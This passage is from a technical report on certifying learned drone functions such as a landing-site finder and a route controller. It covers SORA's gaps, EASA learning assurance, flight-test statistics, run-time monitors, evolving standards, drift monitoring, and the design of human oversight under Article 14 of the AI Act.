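An applicant therefore needs both ratings. The SAIL determines how much proof the authority wants about the whole operation, and the AI level helps determine what the applicant must prove about the learned part. The EU has no binding rule that combines the two. A developer could reasonably begin by collecting flight data where the SAIL is low, but those data may not carry over to higher-SAIL operations. For example, flights over 10,000 fields give a landing-site finder little data about playgrounds.

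### Gaps in SORA for learned functions

None of the 17 objectives is specific to learned software. SORA sets no requirements for training data, for behaviour outside the operational domain or for retraining. One objective requires the designer to define the environmental conditions for safe flight in a way that the crew can measure. This works for wind and temperature but less well for a learned function, because nobody can easily measure whether the fields below the drone resemble the training photographs.

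The closest provision applies at SAIL II, when the designer or the authority identifies novel or complex features with which the designer has very limited experience. EASA then wants a statement that the equipment minimises hazards after a probable failure, supported by a simple written justification with diagrams and a description of how the system works. Function B would surely qualify as novel. But a diagram of a neural network explains little about when the network will mistake a pond for a field, and such a mistake isn't a component failure in the usual sense.

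SORA also defines control in terms of the remote crew. An operation is "in control" when the crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger, which they can't do while the link is down. A pre-programmed return still fits the method because it is a contingency procedure the operator wrote in advance. If function B selects a landing site instead, the operator should describe that behaviour as a contingency procedure too and show that it works. Otherwise, an authority could count every lost link as a loss of control.

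Two other omissions affect the inspection drone. SORA covers deaths but not damage to critical infrastructure. EASA recommends assessing that separately with the organisation responsible for the infrastructure. The inspection drone could meet every SORA requirement and still fall on the line and cut power to a town. SORA doesn't yet address collisions between two drones either, although EASA expects operators of many drones to have a plan for keeping them apart. For drones that fly in relation to one another, as in a light show, EASA recommends looking for faults that could affect them all at once. A fleet with identical copies of function B deserves the same examination, even if the drones fly far apart.

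### JARUS's work on automation

JARUS has addressed automation in separate documents. *JARUS methodology for evaluation of automation for UAS operations* (Bloch-Hansen, Llucia and colleagues, 2023) sets out a framework for judging how automation affects a proposed drone operation. The framework defines levels of automation, includes a method for assessing how they affect safety, and covers the roles of the manufacturer, operator, pilot, service providers and regulator at each level.

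JARUS's later *Whitepaper on the Automation of the Airspace Environment* (2024) explains how such an assessment could connect to SORA. It argues that a single label for a drone can mislead because designers automate functions, not whole systems. For each function, an authority would consider how much safety depends on it, how risky the operation is, and how well the design copes with faults. The more critical the function and the riskier the place, the more mature the technology must be. Maturity means a record of testing or use, with known limits.

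On this approach, function B's camera aiming could be experimental almost anywhere, while its traffic avoidance would need a long track record before the drone flew over a suburb. A resilient design, such as one with a run-time monitor that takes over when function B leaves its safe limits, could justify using less mature technology. In the paper, automation that serves as a safety measure must also demonstrate more maturity the worse the hazard it guards against. That is a sensible condition for giving function B's cameras credit on ground risk.

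JARUS suggests measuring resilience by how often a system reports that it can no longer do its job and requests a human takeover. A function that requests a takeover twice an hour is less resilient than one that does so once in 500 hours. The measure works only for faults that the system detects. A controller that lands on a pond with high confidence never requests a takeover and would score very well, so an authority would also have to count the times when the system should have requested one.

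The white paper offers considerations for regulators but doesn't bind them. Its approach is closer to the FAA's task-by-task framework than to EASA's single AI level. An applicant could use the paper to organise an argument about function B in a SORA application, but the authority would still have to decide how much maturity is enough.

### The UK version

The UK uses its own version of the method, UK SORA. *SAIL levels explained*, a guide from the drone supplier heliguy, describes the same structure, in which ground risk, air risk and safety objectives together determine what an operator must prove before receiving a SORA Operational Authorisation from the CAA. Because the UK is outside EASA's system, an operator with an EASA design verification report should ask the CAA what credit it will give the report.

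Flying close to a power line, in atypical airspace where the CAA's BVLOS roadmap lists no detect and avoid requirement, can put the flight in SORA's air risk class a. On the EU tables, this wouldn't change the SAIL at either site, because the ground risk alone requires SAIL III over farmland and SAIL IV over the suburb. The operator would still benefit from needing less equipment.

It could also simplify function B. If the drone stays close enough to the line to need no traffic avoidance, the developer can remove that part of the controller, where an error could turn the drone towards a helicopter. Route planning could still take the drone out of the protected airspace, so the argument depends on a reliable geofence.

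### Does SORA overstate the risk?

An operator can argue that SORA exaggerates the danger of a small drone. The method applies the highest population density along the route to the whole flight, uses the drone's maximum speed even if it flies slowly, and assumes that most impacts on a person are fatal. EASA describes these assumptions as credible and conservative.

The arithmetic only partly supports this objection. For a drone up to 3 m across, SORA assumes that a crash endangers an area of 65 m². At 50 people per km², that area contains 0.00325 people on average. Multiplying this by the SAIL III rate of 10⁻³ losses of control per hour gives about three deaths per million hours. The suburb has 100 times as many people, but only 10% of them are outdoors and the permitted loss rate is ten times lower, so the result is the same. This is above the target of one death per million hours. SORA's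 bands are coarse, and farmland meets the target only below about 15 people per km². A 2 m drone endangers a smaller area than a 3 m one, and much of the route may be emptier than its densest part, so the real risk is probably lower, but the margin isn't obviously huge.

A better objection is that SORA, like a hazard assessment, leaves out the risk that a drone removes. Power companies also inspect lines by helicopter, flying low and close to the wires. Suppose, with invented numbers, that these flights kill ten crew members per million hours, and that a drone needs three hours to do one hour of the helicopter's work. At SORA's target rate of at most one death on the ground per million flight hours, drones would kill at most three people while replacing a million helicopter hours. Refusing the drone would then lead to more deaths, even before counting people on the ground whom a falling helicopter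 might hit.

That comparison holds only if the drone replaces the helicopter without adding inspections. Because drone flights are cheap, a company may inspect its lines every month instead of every year, which would multiply the drone's total by twelve, to 36. As with automatic avoidance, some of the risk moves from aircrew to the people below. An authority could reasonably take into account the helicopter flights avoided, but SORA has no step for doing so.

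A low number of deaths in insurance claims would not be enough to show that the rules are too strict. Claims come from flights that the existing rules allowed, mostly with a pilot watching or with few people below, so a good record may be partly due to those restrictions. Near misses usually produce no claim. Deaths are also so rare that a short record is inconclusive. A million flight hours without one is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of three per million hours. Showing that the rate is below one per million would take about three million hours without a death, and hours flown by pre-programmed drones would provide little evidence about function B.

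## Proving that a learned function is safe enough, and keeping the proof valid

Other drones' flying hours provide little evidence about function B, so its developer has to produce evidence about function B itself. For conventional software, much of that evidence consists of documents linking each requirement to the code that fulfils it. A learned function lacks these links, and flight tests alone would take far too long to replace them. Developers therefore combine controls on the data and the training with tests, simulation and a simpler backup on board. They have to revisit this evidence whenever the model or its surroundings change.

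### Where the trail from requirement to code breaks

A drone might be required to descend no faster than 3 m/s near the ground. In conventional software, an engineer can point to the line of code that enforces this limit. A reviewer can also trace each line back to a requirement, which exposes code that no requirement calls for.

One requirement is that the drone must not land on water. The landing-site finder may have only a few hundred lines of code, which multiply and add numbers, and a reviewer can trace them all. But the same code could run a network that recognises cats. The finder's behaviour depends on perhaps millions of parameters set by training, and no single one of them means "water". *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, describes this as the gap in current certification, because a machine develops the low-level design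 and that design doesn't trace directly to the function's purpose.

The requirement is also incomplete, because it doesn't say whether a flooded field counts as water. The developer decides that when labelling photographs, so the labelled data become part of the specification, and no code review will find a wrong label. The backward check fails too, because nobody can see what the finder has learned by reading its parameters. If every smooth, pale surface in the training photographs was a field, for example, the finder may have learned that any smooth, pale surface is safe.

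### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA's method is learning assurance, a set of planned checks on the data, the training and the finished model. In the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, these checks must show that errors in the learning process "have been identified and corrected". The model must then meet its requirements at a stated level of performance, including on new data and under disturbance. Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V, with the steps from requirements to code on the left and the tests on the right. EASA adds a second V for the data and the model, so the full diagram is a W.

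EASA can make these objectives from its Concept Paper binding on a particular project. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), an EASA special condition for small aeroplanes with neural networks on board, requires the applicant to show compliance with each applicable objective in the first issue of the Concept Paper. The UK has carried the condition over.

The developer first describes the conditions of use at two levels of detail. The operational domain covers the whole drone and might specify daylight, heights up to 120 m and no snow. EASA also wants a more detailed domain for the learned part that describes the model's inputs. For the landing-site finder, this includes the sun's angle, the area of ground each pixel covers, the amount of blur, and how often each value occurs.

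EASA doesn't prescribe a method for writing this second description. In *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (2025), Werner, Christensen and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center propose one that uses tables for both domains. They tried it on software that uses neural networks to compress the large tables of pre-calculated advice in the collision-avoidance system ACAS X. Their domain was more detailed than others defined for the same use, but a detailed description doesn't make the model safer, and they acknowledge that the method fulfils only some of EASA's objectives.

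The data then have to cover the domain. Six types of ground, four seasons, three light levels, three kinds of weather and three height bands give 648 combinations. At 100 photographs per combination, the developer needs 64,800, although some combinations can't occur. A data set is complete if it covers every combination, and representative if it matches the proportions met in real flights. These goals conflict, because a representative set contains very few photographs of rare combinations, such as playgrounds in sleet. A sensible developer would test on a representative set and on a separate set of rare, dangerous cases.

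The developer also has to check the labels and keep the test data separate from the training data. If labellers get one photograph in 200 wrong, the test can't demonstrate an error rate of one in 10,000. Photographs from the same flight are nearly identical, so if some are in the training set and others are in the test set, the test mostly measures memorisation. Keeping all the photographs from each site in the same set avoids this.

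During training, the developer records the data, settings and software behind each version so that an investigator can later reconstruct how a model was trained. EASA prefers applicants to rely as little as possible on the training tools and to verify the finished model instead. An applicant who wants credit for the tools has to qualify them.

The developer then verifies the model on data it has never seen. If the finder makes no dangerous errors on 30,000 independent photographs, its true rate of such errors is below about one in 10,000 with 95% confidence, provided the photographs represent real use. EASA also asks for a generalisation bound, a numerical limit on how much worse the model might do on new data. Theorists can derive such bounds from a model's complexity, but for large networks they are often too loose to be useful, so most of the evidence for safety comes from the test data.

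Robustness tests disturb the inputs. Testers blur, dim or tilt the picture, or add a smear to the lens, then check whether the chosen site changes. If the finder switches from a meadow to a road because the picture is 2% darker, it isn't ready, however well it scored on the original pictures.

Finally, the developer repeats the verification on the flight hardware. Developers usually train the function on large computers, but the drone's small processor may store numbers less precisely to save power. Rounding could lower a meadow's score from 0.51 to 0.49 and send the drone elsewhere, so the developer runs the same photographs on both machines and compares the answers. Timing also matters, because at 20 m/s a correct answer that arrives four seconds late describes ground 80 m behind the drone.

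Several of these steps still lack settled methods. EASA's *Artificial Intelligence* announces the final report of MLEAP, a two-year project in which Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the company Numalis studied generalisation, data coverage and robustness to find practical ways of meeting the objectives. In the US, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year project, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such functions with confidence.

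### The two files compared

The table assumes that technicians keep inspecting the motors, so function A stays at level D. If the technicians fully and independently verify its output, function A may not need a qualification file.

| Item | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Operational domain | Motor type, load, temperature, hours flown | Terrain, season, light, weather, traffic, state of the link |
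| Data | Vibration records, with few examples of failure | Photographs, flight tracks and simulated encounters |
| Labels | What technicians found when they opened the motor | Marked photographs, and safe manoeuvres worked out for each encounter |
| Main measure | Share of worn motors missed | Dangerous decisions per flight hour, per encounter and per lost link |
| Robustness | Loose sensors, new propellers, electrical noise | Glare, blur, position errors, missing traffic broadcasts |
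| Hardware check | Same results on the workshop computer | Same results on the flight computer, in time, and after a restart |
| Protection if the model is wrong | The technician's inspection | A separate monitor and backup on board |
| Evidence from flights | Predictions compared with inspections | Shadow flights, then limited operations |
| After approval | Periodic comparison with inspections | Logs from every flight and a review of each switch to the backup |

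Function A's file is shorter, but its miss rate is hard to establish because faults are rare. To show with 95% confidence that function A misses fewer than 20% of worn motors, the developer needs it to catch 14 worn motors in a row, since a predictor that missed 20% would do that only 4% of the time. At the invented rate of one fault per 1,000 flight hours, collecting 14 faults takes about 14,000 hours. A company that wants to drop the inspections needs to show a miss rate below 10%, to match the technician, which takes 29 catches in a row. Running worn motors on a test bench would be much quicker, but the results would be valid only if the motors vibrate there as they do in flight.

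### How far flight testing can go

Suppose dangerous failures occur at a constant rate of λ per flight hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than λ, the developer flies without a dangerous failure until that probability falls to 5%. This happens when λT = ln 20 ≈ 3, so T is about 3/λ.

| Rate to demonstrate, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time for 100 drones flying 1,000 hours a year each |
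|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | Under 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3 years |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 30 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 300 years |

A large operator could fly enough to demonstrate the failure rate in the first row. The rate in the last row is the target for a hazardous failure on a large aeroplane, and no drone company will demonstrate it by flying.

In the first row, a single failure raises the requirement from 30,000 hours to about 47,000. A controller whose true failure rate is exactly 10⁻⁴ per hour has only a 5% chance of completing 30,000 hours without a failure. To have a 90% chance of passing, a controller needs a true rate of about one failure in 285,000 hours, nearly 30 times lower than the rate the test demonstrates.

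The formula also treats all hours alike. If a drone has ten dangerous encounters with other aircraft in 100,000 hours, as in the earlier invented example, it will have about three in 30,000 hours. The rest of the time tests little more than the drone's ability to follow a power line undisturbed.

### What other evidence adds

Simulation can supply the missing encounters. A developer could run 30,000 of them in a night, varying the helicopter's speed, the wind and the delay in its broadcasts. If there are no failures, the failure rate is below one in 10,000 encounters. At one encounter per 10,000 flight hours, that is less than one failure in 100 million hours, or 10⁻⁸ per hour, a rate too low for flight testing to show.

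That figure describes the simulated world, and it depends on how faithfully the simulator reproduces glare and gusts and on the encounter rate, which may be ten times higher near a hospital helipad. If function B learned in the same simulator, it may also have learned the simulator's quirks, which would raise its test score. Developers can check a simulator by recreating recorded flights and comparing the results, but only for situations that real drones have already met.

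Shadow operation provides real inputs and suits the landing-site finder well. The finder can pick a site every minute of every inspection flight, and someone can review a sample of the sites afterwards. Shadow operation suits route control less well, because the drone doesn't make the turns that the function chooses, and each of those turns would have changed what the drone met next.

Service experience includes the consequences of errors, but mostly in easy places, because operators start where authorities let them. It can also make the controller look safer than it is. If a pilot corrected function B 40 times in a year without an accident, the 40 errors are much more useful than the absence of accidents for judging the risk of flying with the link down. *Guidelines for Space, Earth Observation, and AAM AI-based Solution Development* (Neophytides, 2026) recommends incremental deployment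 alongside rigorous simulation. It also recommends a deterministic fallback, which is a backup that behaves the same way every time.

### Run-time monitors

A fallback changes what the developer has to prove. Instead of showing that function B almost never makes a dangerous choice, the developer can show that something simpler will stop the drone from acting on one. The arrangement has four parts:

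- the complex controller, here function B;
- a monitor that checks a few measurable limits, such as the distance to a boundary;
- a simple backup, such as braking to a hover;
- a switch that hands control to the backup when the monitor detects that a limit is near.

*Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), from the US-based standards body ASTM, calls this run-time assurance. It offers the method as an alternative to design-time assurance, or proof completed before flight, for a complex function that developers have not assured in the traditional way.

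The switch has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a boundary runs parallel to the power line, 50 m away, and nothing in between endangers anyone. The monitor and motors take half a second to respond, and the drone brakes at 5 m/s², half the rate used for the earlier SORA figure, to allow for a tailwind. Its measured position may be off by 5 m. The margin is the distance flown while the system responds (vt), plus the stopping distance (v²/2a), plus the position error (e).

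| Speed towards the boundary | Response | Braking | Position error | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m/s | 10 m | 40 m | 5 m | 55 m |
| 10 m/s | 5 m | 10 m | 5 m | 20 m |
| 5 m/s | 2.5 m | 2.5 m | 5 m | 10 m |

A drone that turns straight towards the boundary at full speed needs 55 m and has only 50 m, so the developer has to limit its sideways speed. With a limit of 10 m/s, the monitor must take over no later than 30 m from the power line. With a limit of 5 m/s, it can take over as late as 40 m. A rule that depends on speed leaves function B more room than a fixed takeover distance would, because the drone usually flies along the power line and hardly moves sideways.

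If the margins are so wide that the backup takes over on every gusty afternoon, the drone will never finish the inspection, and the operator will want to relax the limits.

### When a monitor justifies a lower assurance level

In conventional aircraft development, if two independent parts must both fail to cause a catastrophe, engineers may develop one to level A and the other to a level no lower than C. For function B, the monitor, switch and backup would be developed to level A and the learned controller to level C, the highest level that EASA's 2024 guidance accepts for machine learning. EASA does not lower the level required of a model merely because it is part of a larger system, so the monitor must be a separate part. The applicant should get EASA's agreement to this argument before building anything.

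The argument holds only if the monitor detects in time every failure it is relied on to catch, and the backup can take over safely wherever the switch may happen. The backup also must not share a weakness with the controller. ASTM requires the run-time assurance parts to meet the assurance level that the safety assessment sets. This is feasible for a geofence because it is a short calculation that engineers can trace and test in the conventional way.

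Sharing sensors can easily remove the benefit. If function B and the geofence both use a position that is wrong by 80 m, the geofence will keep the drone inside a corridor that is 80 m away from the approved one.

Coverage is a harder limit. In the earlier example, function B made one dangerous error per 1,000 hours. A geofence that stopped 99.99% of them would bring the rate down to 10⁻⁷ per hour. But if a tenth of the errors happen inside the boundary, such as landing on a footpath, the geofence can't stop them, and the rate can't fall below 10⁻⁴ per hour however reliable the geofence is.

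Monitoring works worst where judging the controller's output is as difficult as producing it. No simple rule can tell a pond from a field in a photograph, so a monitor for the landing-site finder would also need image recognition, which would raise the same problem of proof. One solution is to survey safe sites along the line in advance and let function B choose only from that list. A conventional monitor can check a choice against a map, but it can't detect obstacles that have appeared since the survey, such as a parked tractor.

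Werner and colleagues mention another option for collision avoidance. The original ACAS X advice is a finished table, so engineers know every correct answer, and a hybrid design called Safety Net can guarantee that the compressed version still gives those answers. No such table exists for a function that has to assess meadows across Europe.

Sometimes no safe fallback exists. A drone with a failing battery over a crowded market can't hover for long or fly home, and a simple vertical descent might be the worst option. Handing control to the backup wouldn't prevent an accident there. The drone controller that Ramos Silva and Burke built has a related limitation. Its server can refuse a command from the language model, but a refusal doesn't by itself give the drone a safe alternative. The developer has to keep the drone out of situations with no safe fallback, by changing the route or having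 it turn back with more battery left.

### The state of the technical standards

ASTM F3269-21, the standard on run-time assurance, has been in force since November 2021. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, including staff from the FAA and Boeing, described the thinking behind this revision. The method began with drones, and the revision widened the standard's title from the flight behaviour of unmanned aircraft to aircraft systems in general.

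The standard for the learned part itself isn't finished. SAE International and EUROCAE have been working since 2019 on a joint text, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. They planned to publish it in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the working group's page, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The first SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. The supporting material and worked examples are due in mid-2027, which will be awkward for small companies because a standard is often hard to use without examples.

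The first issue of the standard, as drafted in August 2025, covers both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. It applies only to models that learn offline from labelled examples, and only up to level C. The applicant first carries out the usual hazard assessment, and if that shows the learned part needs level A or B, the standard doesn't apply. The first issue also leaves out human factors and information security. A second issue is to cover reinforcement learning and other techniques.

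Bezzecchi and colleagues report doubts about the draft standard at both EASA and the FAA. EASA worried that the standard would arrive too late to support the agency's own AI rules. The FAA has a more fundamental concern. It thinks the draft puts too much emphasis on how developers build a model and too little on the finished model. It wants requirements for measurable properties of the finished model, such as its expected error and how much its output changes when an input changes slightly.

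The FAA's position is reasonable, because a careful process can still produce a bad landing-site finder. But measurements are only as good as the test data, and they can't demonstrate the lowest failure rates. Process evidence helps with errors that tests are unlikely to expose, such as a labelling guide that never mentions ice. An applicant who wants approval on both sides should plan to supply both kinds of evidence.

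### Keeping the proof valid after approval

All this evidence concerns one fixed set of parameters, so it doesn't cover a model that keeps learning in flight. Regulators and standards bodies have so far made the same distinction. The FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI and will start with "learned" AI, the draft standard excludes online learning, and EASA will initially accept only models trained offline, as Bezzecchi and colleagues report.

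A model's surroundings can change even after the model is frozen. A new bearing supplier can change how healthy motors vibrate, and function A may then flag all of them or none. Function B may classify a new solar farm beside the line as water or, worse, as a flat field. Engineers call this drift. EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants how they will detect it, along with misuse, cyber threats and unexpected behaviour.

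For function A, the company can compare predictions with what technicians find and watch for changes in the number of warnings. For function B, it can count how often the monitor takes over. Suppose the monitor has taken over twice per 1,000 flight hours for a year, then takes over six times in the next 1,000. If the underlying rate had not changed, six or more takeovers would occur less than 2% of the time, so the company has good reason to investigate, although a windy month might explain the increase.

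Retraining is the obvious remedy, but it can invalidate the earlier proof of safety. Adding 5,000 photographs of snow may fix the mistake with ponds but also change the finder's output on dry land, because training adjusts the same parameters for everything. The developer therefore has to repeat the whole test set, not just the snow images. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that under EASA's guidance, any change to the computer that runs the model also requires an impact analysis to determine which objectives the applicant must meet again. Extending the operational domain to snowy conditions would also require reassessing the hazards and the approval's limits.

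Frequent updates leave each version with too few flight hours to provide much statistical proof of safety. If a fleet flies 100,000 hours a year and the company retrains function B every month, each version flies only about 8,300 hours. That can show at best that failures occur less than about once in 2,800 hours. Replaying old recordings through the new model provides some evidence for the landing-site finder, but much less for the route controller, for the same reason that limits shadow operation. For function B, a yearly update with thorough testing is probably better than a monthly one, unless the old version has a known dangerous fault. In that case, the company should restrict or ground the fleet until the new version is ready.

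All of this monitoring requires records. EASA wants data recorded to monitor safe use, support continuing safety assessment, and help investigate accidents and incidents. For function A, recording the model's version, its prediction and the technician's finding is enough in most cases. Function B also needs its inputs recorded, and ten photographs a second at 1 MB each come to 36 GB per flight hour. A drone could instead keep only the last 30 seconds of photographs in memory, about 300 MB, and save them whenever the monitor takes over, the link drops or the pilot intervenes.

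The saved clips can also be used in incident reports. The AI Act's incident-reporting duties don't apply directly to AI in drones, so operators report under aviation rules, which concentrate on accidents and safety-related events. A pilot who cancels a landing on a pond may see nothing to report, because the drone flew home undamaged. But the case is very useful to the developer, since every other drone with the same frozen model could make the same mistake. The operator's contract should therefore require staff to send such cases to the developer even when the law doesn't. *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026) also proposes a method for continuous safety assurance throughout a system's life.

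## Designing human oversight that can work

The earlier calculations assumed that a supervisor catches 90% of function B's dangerous errors while the link works. An applicant has to show that a real person could notice each of these problems, understand it, choose a response and carry it out before anyone comes to harm. EASA warns authorities that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests they ask whether the expected human role is realistic in normal and abnormal operations.

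### A time budget for a helicopter encounter

*Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024), a copy of SORA's annex on avoiding collisions in flight, explains that the old rules on seeing and avoiding other aircraft assumed a pilot on board. In BVLOS flight, machines have to replace or assist the pilot's eyes, which adds steps between the danger and the response.

In the earlier head-on encounter with a helicopter, the gap closes at 80 m/s, and detection at 2 km leaves 25 seconds. Suppose function B fails to react, but a separate traffic receiver detects the helicopter at that range. The receiver has to be separate because function B can't raise an alarm about something it has missed. The pilot's best response is to send the drone down from 60 m to 20 m, which takes eight seconds at 5 m/s. The other times in this table are invented but plausible for a pilot who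 is already watching this drone:

| Step | Time | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| The receiver confirms the helicopter's track | 3 s | 3 s |
| The alert travels to the pilot | 0.5 s | 3.5 s |
| The pilot notices it | 2 s | 5.5 s |
| The pilot works out what is happening | 5 s | 10.5 s |
| The pilot decides to descend | 3 s | 13.5 s |
| The pilot enters the command | 1 s | 14.5 s |
| The command travels to the drone | 0.5 s | 15 s |
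| The drone descends 40 m | 8 s | 23 s |

The pilot succeeds with two seconds to spare. The pilot needs 11 seconds here to read a traffic picture and choose a manoeuvre, whereas the four-second reaction time used earlier would cover only a simple stop command.

Multiplying the total time by the closing speed gives the shortest detection range at which oversight can work. Small changes move it a long way:

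| Situation | Time needed | Detection range needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot watching this drone | 23 s | 1,840 m |
| Link takes 2 s each way | 26 s | 2,080 m |
| Pilot spends the first 10 s on another drone | 33 s | 2,640 m |
| Display recommends a descent, saving the pilot 4 s | 19 s | 1,520 m |

With a 2 km sensor, the second and third pilots are too late. The fourth row shows why the display matters as much as the radio, since cutting the pilot's thinking time by four seconds helps more than eliminating the link delay.

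The budget should use the longest delay the link allows, not the average. EASA lists the longest time an exchange may take among the main measures of link performance in SORA's objective on radio links. The pilot also needs continuous and timely information about the link. At SAIL III, the farmland drone's grade, an alert when the signal becomes too weak can be enough. If the alert comes early, the pilot can decide what the drone should do next before losing contact.

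Some failures leave no time for a person to respond. A drone that loses all its motors at 60 m hits the ground in about 3.5 seconds, and the simple stop command takes five seconds. EASA notes in its guidance on parachutes that automatic activation may be necessary when reaction time is critical or when the operator can't tell that the parachute is needed. The designer may also add a manual control.

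### Why function A is easier to oversee

If function A warns that a motor will probably need new bearings within twenty flying hours, and the drone flies four hours a day, the technician has about five days to act. That is enough time to inspect the motor, ask the manufacturer about an odd reading, wait for a part and reconsider the decision.

But extra time helps only after a warning. If function A misses the fault, only the inspection schedule will prompt the technician to look. If function A also gives the pilot urgent warnings in flight, the company needs a time budget for those too.

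### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to SAIG, a website that explains the article, the measures must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the context. The organisation using the system must assign trained, competent people to oversee it. The article applies indirectly to drones, because the Commission has to take it into account when it writes aviation rules.

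The article lists five things that the overseer must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

| Ability | Function A | Function B |
|---|---|---|
| Understand the system's limits and monitor it | Know which kinds of bearing wear the training data lacked | See that the drone is nearing snow, which its operational domain excludes |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily | Record a finding before reading the prediction | Practise on simulated flights in which function B is wrong |
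| Interpret the output correctly | Know that a 70% chance of failure is not a diagnosis | Know whether a turn on the screen is planned or under way |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Replace a motor that function A calls healthy | Cancel a landing or pick another site |
| Stop the system safely | Close the program and inspect by hand | Hand control to a simple backup |

The last row is the hardest for function B. An operator can usually leave a stopped factory robot where it is, but a drone stopped in mid-air has to keep hovering, which drains its battery. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what counts as a safe stop at each point on the route.

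The last two abilities also disappear when the link fails, however well the pilot understands function B.

### Four forms of oversight

Lawyers often sort oversight by how closely a person is involved. In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems* describes one model in which a person monitors a particular automated process and another in which a person keeps only general control, such as deciding whether to use the system. The forms that matter for function B map roughly onto EASA's AI levels:

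| Form of oversight | Likely AI level | What happens if the pilot does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot approves each action | 2A | The drone carries on as before |
| The pilot supervises and can override | 2B | Function B carries out its plan |
| The pilot steps in after an alert ("remote" oversight) | 3A | Function B carries on |
| A separate system watches function B ("delegated" oversight) | Probably 3B | The separate system decides whether to step in |

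The right-hand column matters more than the names. Suppose function B detects the helicopter this time and proposes a descent while the pilot is looking elsewhere. The drone keeps flying towards the helicopter if the descent needs the pilot's approval, but descends if the pilot only has a veto.

A veto works only if the pilot's objection reaches the drone before the drone acts. Here that takes 12 seconds, 11 for the pilot's work and one for the link. The ten-second pause suggested earlier for version 2 of function B would be too short, because the objection would arrive two seconds after the descent began. A 12-second pause would be just long enough, but it would use up nearly all the time that could have covered a late detection.

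For traffic avoidance, it is probably better to start the descent at once and let the pilot stop it, because a late descent could be fatal and an unnecessary one over a field does little harm. For landing, it is probably better to wait for the pilot's approval, because a bad landing can't be undone. If the battery is healthy, function B can keep the drone hovering for a minute while the pilot studies the site. A designer can use both arrangements on one drone, although EASA's rules would give the whole system the higher of the two AI levels.

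Oversight by alert depends on the quality of the alerts. Ten drones flying for eight hours log 80 flight hours in a shift. At the invented rate of one dangerous error per 1,000 flight hours, an error would occur about every 12 shifts. If the alert also goes off falsely once in ten flight hours, the pilot hears eight false alarms a shift, or 100 for each real error. Raising the threshold would cut the false alarms but might also suppress the alert for the real error. And if a landing-site finder mistakes a pond for safe ground with high confidence, it won't raise an alert at any threshold.

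### Can a machine provide human oversight?

The terms "remote" and "delegated" oversight come from Proposed Issue 03 of EASA's Concept Paper. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* describes remote oversight as a person intervening only after an alert, and delegated oversight as an independent "operational oversight system" imitating a watchful human. EASA intends both to satisfy Article 14.

The practical case for delegating oversight to a machine is strong. A machine can react in a tenth of a second, doesn't get bored and, if it is on board, keeps working when the link fails. People would still design it, set its limits, read its records and decide whether the drone flies at all. That resembles the general control that In Principle describes. Article 14 also lets providers build oversight measures into the system and requires measures that suit the system's autonomy. This could favour an automatic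 safeguard where no person could act in time.

The main objection is that Article 14 calls for oversight by "natural persons" during use. An engineer who set a limit last spring is a natural person but isn't overseeing today's flight. A practical objection is that people are valuable as overseers partly because they can recognise situations nobody planned for, such as a wedding party in the field where the drone is about to land. A machine built to imitate a watchful person would need some of that ability. It could miss the same things as function B if it learned from the same photographs, and a machine that checked only a few simple limits would just be a run-time monitor.

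On a plain reading, delegated oversight alone doesn't meet Article 14. A stronger design would add a person who watches the whole fleet and can suspend flights. That person couldn't correct a single descent in eight seconds, but could ground the other drones after one mistook a snow-covered pond for a field. EASA may have room to accept less because, for aviation, the Commission only has to take the article into account. The question will stay open at least until EASA settles the draft.

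### How many drones one person can supervise

The usual starting point is fan-out, a measure Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich proposed for robots in 2003. It uses neglect time (NT), which is how long a drone can work acceptably without attention, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the pilot then needs to spend on it.

If a drone can fly unattended for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of attention, it takes up one minute in every ten. The pilot can serve ten such drones in turn:

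fan-out = (NT + IT) / IT = NT / IT + 1 = 9 / 1 + 1 = 10

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell added waiting time (WT) in a 2008 paper on supervising several drones. A drone may wait while the pilot deals with another one, while the pilot works out what this one is doing, or because the pilot hasn't noticed that it needs help. One minute of waiting cuts the answer almost in half:

fan-out = NT / (IT + WT) + 1 = 9 / (1 + 1) + 1 = 5.5, or 5 whole drones

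The second formula counts all waiting as if it used up the pilot's time. That is right for the minute a pilot spends studying an unfamiliar map, but too strict when a drone sits safely in a queue while the pilot does useful work elsewhere. If all the waiting were harmless, each drone would need one minute of attention in every 11, and the pilot could serve 11 drones. So an applicant has to say what the drone is doing while it waits, because a minute's wait is acceptable for a drone hovering over a field with half a battery but not for one flying towards a helicopter.

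Both formulas also use averages, whereas drones ask for help at awkward moments. If each one needs attention a tenth of the time, at random, the chance that the pilot is already busy when a particular drone calls is roughly:

| Drones supervised | Chance that the pilot is busy with another |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 61% |

The real figures would be worse because this calculation ignores the queue that builds up. The calls also may not be independent. If a thunderstorm makes all ten drones call at once, the last one waits nine minutes.

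Fan-out is therefore useful for routine work, such as checking photographs or approving the next stretch of line, but it can't justify relying on the pilot to avoid a helicopter. With two seconds to spare in the time budget, a person can protect only one drone this way. A company that wants a higher ratio has to give urgent avoidance to an automatic function and prove that the function is reliable enough for that task.

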